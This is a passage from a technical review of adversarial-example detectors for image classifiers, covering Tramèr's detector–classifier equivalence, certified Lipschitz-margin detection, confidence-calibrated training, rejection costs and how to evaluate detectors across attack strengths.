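2. If the system rejects x′, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts, and answers with the class of that input.
3. If there is no such input, it guesses.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image x by at most ε/2 to get x′. The search always finds an input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the system accepts x. Any input it finds is within ε/2 of x′, and therefore within ε of x. The system never accepts an input that close to x under a wrong label, so the answer is right.

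Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as L1, L2 and L-infinity do. The usual measure of an adversarial patch (a sticker covering part of the scene) doesn't, so the theorem doesn't cover patches. Rejecting a clean image must also count as an error; otherwise, a detector that flags every image would count as perfect. The new classifier needs no extra training data, but the search in step 2 may be infeasible for a deep network.

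Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input whenever some other input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose it accepted an altered image x′, within ε of the clean image x, under a wrong label. Then every point within ε/2 of x′ would have that wrong label, including the point halfway between x and x′. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is right, so this can't happen. The detector also rejects clean images near the boundary, so its accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack. The same factor of two appeared in the toy classifier, where the noise test couldn't tell an attack of twice the minimum size from a clean image.

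Some limits on classifiers therefore carry over to detectors at twice the distance. Tramèr cites a proof that, for certain tasks, no classifier can be both accurate and robust at some distance ε. It follows that no detector for those tasks can be both accurate and robust at 2ε. (The paper gives this distance as ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε.)

### Claims that imply too much

Suppose someone claims that a CIFAR-10 detector and its classifier together handle 90% of images correctly at 8/255. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255. In 2021, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Researchers would be very sceptical of a claim to beat that record by about 11 points, and Tramèr argues that they should be just as sceptical of the claim about the detector.

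To apply this check to 14 published detectors, Tramèr converted their results with a simple bound:

accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error on clean images)

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4, and had a clean error of 5%. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier at an L2 budget of 2 reached 10%.

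Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The table shows five detectors that earlier sections have described.

| Detector | Data and budget ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
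| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Noise test plus step count | ImageNet, L-infinity 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |
| Odds test | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

None of this proves that a detector doesn't work. The implied classifier may need an impossibly long search for each image, and perhaps unlimited computation would make classifiers robust. Tramèr doubts it, because robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples, already reaches 100% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images and falls short only on new images.

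A more basic reason is that most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr reads their detection rates as estimates of the worst case within ε. The theorem doesn't contradict designers who claim only that their detector catches PGD at 8/255. But if they claim it is robust at that distance, either they have made a breakthrough in classification or their attacks were too weak. So far, the attacks have usually been too weak. Carlini and Wagner's attacks in 2017 or those of Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues in 2020 defeated many of these detectors.

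Passing this check is only weak evidence that a detector works. The odds test passed because its claimed robustness was lower than what the best classifier already achieved, but the mimicry attack still got almost every example past the test at the same budget of 8/255.

One MNIST detector was claimed to withstand detector-aware attacks with an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. This undermines the claim, because an attacker can often submit a genuine image of another digit.

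### A guarantee from the classifier's lead

A certified detector comes with a proof that it flags every successful attack within ε, whatever method produced it. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, from October 2026, derives this guarantee from two quantities. The first is the classifier's lead q, the gap between its highest logit and the next highest. The second is the Lipschitz constant L. If the input moves by an L2 distance r, the vector of logits moves by at most L·r.

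The gap between two logits can then change by at most √2·L·r. A successful attack has to use up the right class's lead on the clean image, q(x), and then build the wrong class's lead, q(x′). For any attack of size at most ε, therefore,

q(x) + q(x′) ≤ √2 · L · ε

The detector doesn't have access to the clean image, but q(x) can't be negative, so q(x′) is at most √2·L·ε for any successful attack within the budget. Flagging every image whose lead is no larger than that therefore catches all such attacks. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is about 0.42, so a clean image with a lead of 1.0 passes, but one with a lead of 0.3 is falsely flagged.

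The threshold rises in proportion to ε, so false alarms rise too. The researchers tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, whose design keeps L at 1. Detection was 100% at every budget, as the rule guarantees.

| Guaranteed L2 budget ε | Spread evenly over the image | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5/255 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.4/255 | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 95% |

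The usual 8/255 attack, with an L2 size of up to 1.74, is far beyond any budget at which this detector would be usable. (The paper's discussion credits the fully certified detector with an FPR of 35% to 41% at ε = 0.5, but in its results those figures belong to two approximate versions.)

The paper reports that its rule raises far fewer false alarms than the standard alternative, which flags an image when its certified radius is below ε. The certified radius is the distance within which the label provably can't change. On the same network, the alternative flagged 59% of clean images at ε = 0.3. But the certified radius is q/(√2·L), so the two rules are mathematically identical. The difference in false alarms must come from how the researchers calculated the radii or ran the comparison, not from the new inequality.

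Many of the false alarms come from protecting clean images that sit almost on the decision boundary. Suppose the detector used half the threshold, √2·L·ε/2. Every clean image it accepts has a lead above that value, so by the inequality any successful attack on such an image ends with a lead below it, and the detector flags the result. On SortNet, the false-alarm rate for a guarantee at ε = 1.0 would then fall from 95% to 58.5%. The guarantee would no longer cover attacks that start from clean images the detector rejects. Whether that is acceptable depends on the application, since an attacker trying to get a forbidden picture past a content filter might start from one of those images. This is the same factor of two as Tramèr's, because his definition also excludes images that the system rejects when clean.

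### Ordinary networks get a weaker guarantee

For a standard network, any bound on L that holds everywhere is too loose to use. The Lipschitz-margin paper estimates L around each incoming image instead. Its simpler detector attacks the incoming image z itself, for up to ten steps within distance ε, and ends at a point z′. Write q(z′) for the lead that z's predicted label still has at z′, which is negative if the label has changed. The detector estimates

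L′ = ( q(z) − q(z′) ) / ( √2 · ε )

and flags the image when q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε. Substituting L′ turns the right-hand side into q(z) − q(z′), so the condition is just q(z′) ≤ 0. In other words, the detector flags an image exactly when its own attack manages to change the label.

That is Tramèr's converse construction with a search radius of ε instead of ε/2. Every adversarial example within the budget is within ε of its original image, which has a different label, so a perfect search would catch them all. It would also flag every clean image within ε of a boundary, so the false alarms below depend heavily on the classifier.

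| Classifier | FPR at ε = 0.1 | FPR at 0.5 | FPR at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.5% | 8% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 29% | 93% | over 99% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 9% | 34% | 55% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 3% | 14% | 25% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, smoothing detector | 17% | 51% | 100% |

A second version, which also looks for a nearby point where the lead is as large as possible, gives nearly the same rates. On ResNet-50, both versions caught at least 98.8% of attacks at every budget. Those budgets are tiny, though. An L2 size of 1.0 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image changes each pixel value by about two-thirds of one step on the 0–255 scale.

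The last row needs a caveat. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image by majority vote, then uses the size of the majority to calculate how much the image could change without altering the result. The comparison detector flags an image when that distance is below ε, and it flagged every clean image from ε = 0.6 upwards. With the noise used (σ = 0.25) and 512 copies, even a unanimous vote guarantees a distance of only about 0.55, assuming the usual failure probability of 0.1%, so these settings made the result at 0.6 inevitable. Stronger noise would have increased the distance it could guarantee, but probably reduced accuracy. Smoothing is also slow, taking 3.8 seconds per ImageNet image compared with 0.19 for the simpler detector.

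The researchers count a detected adversarial example as certified when the local estimate L′ is large enough for the proof to apply. On ResNet-50, 20% to 43% of attacks met this condition with the simpler detector and 64% to 80% with the other. Checking the condition requires the clean original, which is available in an experiment but not in deployment, so users of a deployed detector can't tell which rejections the proof covers.

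The certified share also depends on the attack. When a detector-aware attack maximized the wrong class's lead, the certified share for the simpler detector on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 fell from 76% to 9%. Estimating L′ from several searches raised it to 98%, but added about two percentage points to the FPR and took 2.6 times the computing time.

The detector still caught all of those attacks on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% of attempts got past it on ImageNet. But the attack targeted the lead rather than the detector's search, and the search is the part that can fail. On ImageNet at ε = 0.1, the simpler detector already missed 12.6% of the successful examples, so an attack designed to mislead the search would probably succeed more often.

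A detector raises fewer false alarms when the classifier is more robust. Adversarial training cut the second version's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%, while the detector still caught more than 99% of attacks. After training, clean images were further from the decision boundary, so fewer of them looked like attacks.

### Confidence that fades with size

If rejecting everything near a decision boundary also rejects too many clean images, a designer can have the classifier label images with small perturbations correctly and have the system reject only those with larger ones.

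An early method along these lines came from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be fully confident in the right label everywhere within ε. It teaches nothing about what happens beyond, and adversarial examples often turn up just outside. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, CCAT, teaches the network to become less certain as the perturbation grows. For K classes, the target is

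λ · (100% on the right class) + (1 − λ) · (1/K on every class), with λ = ( 1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε )^ρ

and λ = 0 beyond ε. At the edge of the budget the network should have no idea, and the hope is that it stays that way further out. The system then rejects any image whose top class falls below a confidence threshold, which Stutz and colleagues set so that it rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images.

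They trained only on L-infinity attacks and tested with seven kinds of attack, using up to 50 restarts and keeping the worst result for each image. The table shows the error rate among images that the attacker could get accepted. Models trained with ordinary adversarial training had the same option to reject images. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Data and attack | Adversarial training | CCAT |
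|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 (as in training) | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.4 | 100% | 11.9% |
| SVHN, L-infinity 0.03 (as in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, L-infinity 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.03 (as in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2.0 | 98.4% | 52.2% |

On MNIST, the uncertainty generalized very well to larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, it helped against L2 attacks but did almost nothing against L-infinity attacks of twice the size used in training. The older detectors did even worse. At a perturbation size of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the error was 99.0% with local intrinsic dimensionality and 94.1% with the Mahalanobis detector.

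CCAT's weakness is that its target confidence falls quickly as the perturbation grows. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the value Stutz and colleagues used, the target for the right class drops to 41% at a tenth of the perturbation budget and to about 10%, no better than a guess, at half the budget. CCAT therefore learns to give low confidence to perturbed inputs that an ordinary adversarially trained network would label correctly.

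### Putting a price on rejection

The usual way of scoring such systems hides this problem, because rejecting an altered image costs nothing. A self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to step in. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, therefore charge for rejection according to the size r of the perturbation. The charge is highest for a clean image and never rises as r grows. They use two forms:

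- The step cost is 1 if r is at most α₀·ε, and 0 beyond that.
- The ramp cost is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ. With t = 2, rejecting a perturbation of half the budget costs 0.25.

For each image, the attacker chooses the perturbation within ε that causes the largest loss. The loss is 1 if any perturbation within ε is accepted under a wrong label. Otherwise, it is the largest penalty the attacker can cause by getting a perturbation rejected. The total robust loss is the average over all images.

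By this measure CCAT did very badly. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, it rejected only 1.82% of clean images and handled 75.5% of images correctly when rejecting altered ones carried no penalty. Yet for 99.3% of images, Chen and colleagues found a perturbation of at most 0.02 that made CCAT reject the image. The training target explains much of this, because with Stutz and colleagues' MNIST budget of 0.3, a perturbation of 0.02 lowers the target confidence to about 55%.

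Chen and colleagues propose a simple alternative: take a classifier and reject every input within some distance b of its decision boundary. Suppose a clean image is at distance d from the boundary. A perturbation smaller than d − b can't bring it into the rejected band, so the system still labels it correctly. Getting accepted under a wrong label means crossing the whole band, which takes a perturbation larger than d + b. For the toy classifier, where d = 0.5, and an attack straight towards the boundary:

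| Band b | Labelled correctly up to | Rejected up to | Wrong label accepted beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Increasing protection against large perturbations reduces correct labelling of small ones by the same amount. As b approaches 0.5, the system can withstand attacks of almost twice the distance to the boundary, but it rejects nearly every input that isn't perfectly clean. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this trade-off on all data. The trade-off can still be worthwhile if the penalty for rejecting an input falls as r grows.

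Their detector, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), uses PGD to look for a label change within a small fixed distance of the input, and rejects the input if it finds one. The simpler detector in the Lipschitz-margin paper uses the same test, but it sets the search radius to match the attacker's budget, while CPR sets it to limit false alarms. On MNIST, a radius of 0.1 rejected about 1% of correctly classified clean images. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, keeping that rejection rate to 5% allowed a radius of only 0.0055, or 1.4/255.

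The attacks took CPR's search into account. Some looked for small perturbations that the system would reject, and others for an image that the classifier would mislabel with high confidence both before and after the search. The table gives the total robust loss, where lower is better. "Free" means that a rejection adds to the loss only if the image is clean, and "charged" means that rejecting a perturbation of up to a tenth of the budget counts as a loss of 1. The second column shows results for an adversarially trained classifier that rejects low-confidence inputs. CPR also used adversarial training.

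| Data and L-infinity budget | Confidence threshold, charged | CCAT, free | CCAT, charged | CPR, charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

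CCAT also looks weaker here than in its own paper even when rejection is free. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their stronger attacks.

The sizes of the bands explain most of CPR's results. On MNIST, the classifier had trained against perturbations of up to 0.3 and the band added 0.1, which is just enough for perturbations of up to 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had trained at 8/255 and the band added 1.4/255, for a total of 9.4/255, well short of 16/255. The paper's headline improvement on CIFAR-10, at least 7.3%, is relative to the best competing method. At 16/255, the better of the two CPR versions still had a loss of 0.78.

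CPR did worse than the best confidence threshold in only one comparison, on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.3 with the ramp cost and t = 2, where its loss was 0.13 against 0.08. An image 0.3 from the boundary enters the rejected band when perturbed by 0.2, and rejecting it there has a ramp cost of (1 − 0.2/0.3)², or 0.11. Most of CPR's loss in this comparison probably came from rejecting images that the classifier alone would have labelled correctly.

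## How should a detector be tested across attack strengths?

Proofs cover only small perturbations, so most claims about detectors still rest on experiments, and an experiment covers only the attacks that someone ran. MEAD, a framework Granese and colleagues published in 2022, broadens the test by attacking each image in many ways. It counts the detector as successful on an image only if the detector catches every attack that worked.

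### The MEAD grid

The grid covers three norms, plus an attack that rotates and shifts the image:

| Norm | Attacks | Budgets |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | PGD | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40 |
| L2 | PGD | 0.125, 0.25, 0.3125, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 |
| L2 | DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, HopSkipJump | one setting each |
| L-infinity | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 0.03125, 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 0.3125, 0.5 |
| L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner, Square Attack | one setting each |
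| None | Rotation and shift | up to 30 degrees on CIFAR-10, 60 on MNIST |

HopSkipJump and Square Attack use only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

FGSM, BIM and PGD each maximise a loss, and Granese and colleagues ran them with four different losses. Here, p denotes the class probabilities of the clean image and p′ those of the altered image.

- Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is −ln p′(right class).
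- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ p · ln(p/p′), summed over the classes.
- The Fisher-Rao distance is 2 · arccos( Σ √(p · p′) ).
- The Gini impurity score is 1 − √( Σ p′² ).

The first three increase as an attack moves the prediction away from where it started or from the right class. The Gini score is highest when the classifier is undecided. With two classes, it is 0 when the classifier is certain, 0.09 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.29 at a tie. It drops again if the attack goes further and the wrong class pulls ahead. Cross-entropy is 0.69 at a tie and keeps growing, reaching 6.9 when the probability of the right class is down to 0.1%. A Gini attack therefore tends to stay near the decision boundary, while a cross-entropy attack goes well past it.

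For each norm and budget, MEAD discards the altered images that didn't fool the classifier. An image counts as a true positive only if the detector flags all of its remaining versions; otherwise it counts as a miss.

### Why the choice of loss matters

The next table shows results for PGD on CIFAR-10 at an L1 budget of 40. NSS is the detector based on natural scene statistics.

| Loss | Fools the classifier | Feature squeezing, AUROC | LID, AUROC | NSS, AUROC |
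|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95% | 99.0% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| KL divergence | 62% | 99.0% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Fisher-Rao | 54% | 99.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Gini | 70% | 71.4% | 93.3% | 80.1% |
| All four (MEAD) | 2.8 of 4 attacks on average | 74.6% | 54.9% | 76.1% |

A test with the usual loss would rate feature squeezing as almost perfect. Averaged over all the L1 budgets, its AUROC was 92.8% with cross-entropy, 73.5% with Gini and 75.4% under MEAD. (MEAD can come out above the worst single loss because an image on which the Gini attack fails still counts as caught if the detector flags the others.)

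Granese and colleagues explain that detectors trained only on clean images easily mistake an image on the boundary for a natural one. Feature squeezing may miss such images because its score measures how far the probabilities move when the image is smoothed. Suppose smoothing undoes an attack completely and returns the right class to 100%. If the attack had pushed the right class down to 0.1%, the L1 distance between the probabilities before and after smoothing is almost 2. If it had stopped at 52% for the wrong class and 48% for the right one, the distance is only 1.04, below the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14. DeepFool also stops just past the boundary, and feature squeezing had an AUROC of only 66.0% against it. Checking whether smoothing changes the label should catch such images even when the probabilities move too little to reach the threshold.

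LID shows the reverse pattern for L1 attacks. It detected the Gini images most easily, which fits the idea that half-finished attacks, unlike confident ones, don't resemble clean data in the last layers. But its AUROC for detecting all four attacks was only 54.9%, about 29 points below its worst result for a single loss. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because LID compares each image with a random sample of clean images. The more versions of an image it scores, the more likely it is that at least one gets a low score.

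Granese and colleagues also used a two-dimensional example to show that a detector specializes in the loss used to create its training attacks. They drew 300 points from each of two overlapping Gaussian clouds, trained a small classifier on them, and attacked it with PGD until its accuracy was 50%. A detector trained on cross-entropy attacks was 71% accurate on those attacks and 62% accurate on Gini attacks. A detector trained on Gini attacks was 87% accurate on those and 63% accurate on cross-entropy attacks. Training on both gave 66.3% accuracy on cross-entropy attacks and 79.8% on Gini attacks.

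### What the averages hide

NSS, KD+BU and LID had trained only on PGD at 0.03125 in L-infinity. MagNet, like feature squeezing, uses only clean images. It learns to reconstruct them and flags inputs that it reconstructs badly or whose predicted probabilities change after reconstruction. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 under MEAD, in percent:

| Norm and budget | NSS | KD+BU | LID | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
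|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 5 | 48.5 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 43.9 |
| L1, 40 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 54.9 | 74.6 | 52.7 |
| L2, 0.25 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 47.9 | 75.9 | 47.3 |
| L2, 2 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 81.5 | 73.7 | 56.9 |
| L-infinity, 0.03125 | 83.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 | 58.6 |
| Average over the grid | 71.8 | 53.0 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 64.6 |

NSS has the best average, but a small perturbation is enough to beat it. PGD with cross-entropy at an L2 budget of 0.25 (about 1.2/255 per colour value if spread evenly) fooled the classifier on 78% of images. Against this attack, NSS had an AUROC of 55.9%.

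Even the ranking of detectors depends on how their scores are averaged. The published averages give equal weight to the three norms and the rotation attack, so rotation, a single attack that fooled the classifier on 24% of images, makes up a quarter of each score. Without it, feature squeezing would lead with 67.7%, ahead of NSS with 66.2%.

Granese and colleagues conclude that detectors recognise large perturbations more easily. That holds for NSS under L1 and L2, but not for feature squeezing, whose AUROC under L1 peaked at 78.1% at a budget of 20 and then declined.

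The rule that every successful attack must be caught also changes what counts as chance. If k attacks on an image succeed, the lowest of their k detector scores decides whether the image counts as caught. For a detector that gives every input an independent random score, that lowest score exceeds the score of a random clean image with probability 1/(k + 1), so with four successful attacks, guessing has an AUROC of 20% instead of 50%. Granese and colleagues call KD+BU worse than a random detector in most settings. At the L-infinity budget of 0.03125, however, about eight of the 12 attacks on each image succeeded, so independent guessing would score about 11%, against KD+BU's 29.2%. Real scores for versions of the same image are correlated, so the fair chance level lies somewhere between 11% and 50%. As Granese and colleagues point out, the number of attacks also helps to explain why detectors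 did worst in L-infinity, where MEAD pools the most attacks.

MEAD takes the worst case over the attacks at each budget but then averages over the budgets, so its results don't cover an attacker who picks the best budget for each image. Its attacks are also all oblivious to the detector. Granese and colleagues acknowledge this limit and planned to add attackers who know the detector.

### Stating the claim and fixing the threshold

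Before running any attacks, a detector's designers should state which changes it is meant to catch, in which norm, up to what size, and what the attacker is assumed to know. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this the threat model and argue that without one, a claim is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, for example with a change so large that it replaces the whole picture.

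The designers should then set the threshold once, on clean images kept apart from the test set, and use it against every attack. In DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, the developers instead adjusted each detector for each attack to make the false positive rates roughly equal. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objects that the defender has to commit first and the attacker then responds. A defender who knew which attack was coming could do far more than move a threshold. Even after the adjustment, the false positive rates ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%, so the detection rates can't be compared.

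The false positive rate (FPR) should be low because attacks are probably rare. If one upload in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector with a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and an FPR of 5% flags about 51 of the 1,000, and about 50 of those are clean. At an FPR of 0.1%, about half of the flagged uploads are adversarial. Measuring such a low rate takes many clean images. With only 1,000, an FPR of 0.1% means a single false alarm, so a small test can only support a claim about an FPR of 1% or 5%.

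### Choosing the strengths

The sweep should start at the smallest change that fools the classifier. Minimum-size attacks such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 find approximately that point for each image. The budget can then double at each step, say from 0.5/255 to 8/255 in L-infinity. The intermediate steps are necessary because an attack may evade detection most often at one of them. The Fourier detector, for example, missed more AutoAttack examples at 1/255 than at smaller or larger budgets.

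The strongest attack tested should make the largest change that leaves the picture recognisable. Carlini criticises DEEPSEC for using budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, three and six times the usual size, because people often struggle to label images altered by 0.1. An attacker can turn any image plain grey at 0.5, the largest budget in MEAD, and DEEPSEC went up to 0.6. Such large budgets make detectors look good. MagNet's AUROC was 58.6% at 0.03125 but 98.0% at 0.5, and both count equally in its average.

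For attacks with a confidence parameter κ, the tester can raise κ from 0 until the perturbation exceeds the largest plausible size. Since κ values aren't comparable across networks, the tester should report the perturbation size and the probability the network assigns to the wrong class with each result.

A detector should also be tested under more than one norm. On L1 attacks, MagNet stayed between 43.9% and 52.7% at every budget, and L-infinity tests alone would not have revealed this. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers don't have to respect a norm, but they consider such tests useful because a system that fails against changes that are small under a norm will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. In each norm, at least one attack should aim for the decision boundary, as the Gini loss does, and at least one should aim for high confidence.

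### Counting what succeeded

An altered image that the classifier still labels correctly isn't a successful attack, so it should count neither for nor against the detector. But discarding failures can make a weak attack look strong. DEEPSEC tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier only on examples that had fooled an undefended one. These were 134 of 1,000 examples from a one-step attack called LLC and all 1,000 from its iterative version, ILLC. The adversarially trained classifier correctly labelled 61.2% of the LLC examples and 83.7% of the ILLC examples, which makes LLC look stronger. But it mislabelled only about 52 LLC examples, compared with about 163 ILLC examples, and DEEPSEC didn't test it on the other 866 LLC images.

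A low attack success rate can also be a sign of a programming error. DEEPSEC reported that FGSM at ε = 0.3 fooled its MNIST classifier 30.4% of the time. Carlini reran the published code and got 38.3%, then attacked the same network with another software library and got 61%.

At every attack strength, a tester should report the attack's success rate, the detector's true positive rate at the fixed threshold, and the undetected success rate, which combines the two. For minimum-size attacks, which should always succeed eventually, perturbation size matters more than the success rate.

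### A good average with a bad worst case

Suppose a detector faces 100 images at five L-infinity budgets. The images fall into five groups of 20, and all the numbers are invented.

| Images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Group B | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Group C | Attack fails | Escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
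| Group D | Attack fails | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Group E | Attack fails | Attack fails | Escapes | Caught | Caught |
| Fools the classifier | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Successful attacks caught | 50% | 75% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Undetected success rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

An attacker who chooses the right budget for each image gets 60% of the images past the detector, three times as many as at the best single budget. This works because groups A, C and E each escape detection at the smallest budget that fools the classifier, which differs from group to group. Averaged over the five budgets, the detector catches 81% of successful attacks and the undetected success rate is only 12%. A test at 8/255 alone would show no undetected successes.

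Taking the worst case for each image over all strengths up to ε also prevents a detector's measured performance from improving as the attacker's budget grows. In one DEEPSEC table, MNIST examples with a limit of 0.2 were harder to detect than those with a limit of 0.5, even though an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can use 0.2. Carlini attributes this result to FGSM, which takes one step of the full size.

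The worst-case figure of 60% assumes an attacker who knows the detector or can try again after a rejection. Some services would block an account after the first few rejections, so the figure may be too pessimistic for them. An attacker with one blind attempt per image would get at most 20% through in this example. Testers can report both figures, along with the number of attempts behind the worst case, because more attempts will get more images past even a detector that guesses at random. Averages alone are a poor substitute for the worst case, since rare failures hardly affect them and an attacker looks for exactly those failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a billion.

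### Adding attacks on the detector

All the tests described so far can be run with oblivious attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know about the detector, but Carlini and colleagues consider such tests of "very limited utility". They report that Carlini and Wagner regret not having made this clearer in their 2017 survey. The survey included oblivious attacks only to show that some detectors failed even against them, but later researchers cited it to justify testing against oblivious attacks alone.

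The sweep also needs a second curve, for attacks that know the detector, because security evaluations usually assume that the design is public. Some details can stay secret if the detector's owner can easily replace them and an attacker can't work them out from the system's outputs. For example, the detector can draw secret random noise for each image, as long as the attacker knows how it draws the noise. A single fixed noise pattern shouldn't count as secret if an attacker can recover it by comparing inputs and outputs.

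Existing attacks aren't enough at their default settings, which their inventors tuned against other defences. The tester should work out what could make an attack fail against this detector and build one that avoids the problem. The attack should also be retuned at every perturbation budget ε, since the best balance between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector changes with ε.

The idea behind a detector may still have value after an attack of this kind succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they defeated may improve robustness, but that the designers must show this by testing against a strong attack of their own.

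### Is the attack itself strong enough?

When an attack fails, either the detector works or the attack is poor. To tell which, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed hiding adversarial examples in the system and checking whether the attack finds them (*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, 2022).

For a classifier with a detector, their test works like this:

1. Take a clean image and make many slightly altered copies well inside the budget. Then make one or more copies at exactly distance ε, and redraw each of these until the detector accepts it.
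2. Keep the classifier's feature layers but replace its last layer with a new one, trained to separate the inner copies from the outer ones without error. Every outer copy is now an undetected adversarial example within the budget.
3. Run the original attack on the clean image. It should find an adversarial example, since at least one exists.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. The testers also try about as many random perturbations as the attack makes queries. If the random perturbations do nearly as well as the attack, the test was too easy to be very informative.

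An attack that ignores the detector might still pass the test, because a detector built for the original task may rarely reject anything in the new task. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test. They plant outer copies that the detector rejects, reverse the detector's decision, and require the attack to find those copies. Only an attack that responds to the detector should pass both tests.

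Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, all with L-infinity budgets, and the original attacks on 11 of them failed. Three of the 13 were detectors, which they ran at a false positive rate of 5%. One came from Yang and colleagues and, judging by its description, is ML-LOO. Its designers' attack did not take the detector into account, and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues then wrote an attack that fools the classifier while matching the features of an ordinary image. It scored 99% and cut the share of images the system handled correctly from the published 99% to below 12%.

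Another was the honeypot detector. The attack by Bryniarski and colleagues had already defeated it, but that attack didn't get a perfect score either, so a stronger one may exist. The small drop in the attack's success at the larger perturbation budget was an earlier sign of this.

An evaluation can pass this test and still be flawed, as two did. In one, the evaluators used a sound attack but set it to move inputs away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, random perturbations succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test couldn't separate good attacks from bad. The test also covers only one perturbation budget at a time. For a sweep, it makes sense to repeat it at least at the smallest and largest budgets, because an attack tuned at 8/255 can be weak at 2/255.

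### What recent papers report

The detector papers from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how thoroughly they test across attack strengths. Bayram and Cordy raised the budget of an attack aimed at their detector, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit did so only for attacks not aimed at theirs, and Corbino used one budget and one photograph. These papers show that a detector can be published without a full sweep of attack strengths, though they are too few to show what is normal in the field.

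*GraphRectify*, from October 2026, tests its detector thoroughly in most respects, but at only one attack strength, 8/255. The detector reads features from four stages of a classifier and models how they relate to one another. When someone replaces the classifier, the method adapts the new features so that the old detector can use them. The experiments cover all 2,700 combinations of three datasets, three changes of classifier, five amounts of training data, five versions of the detector, four attacks and three random seeds.

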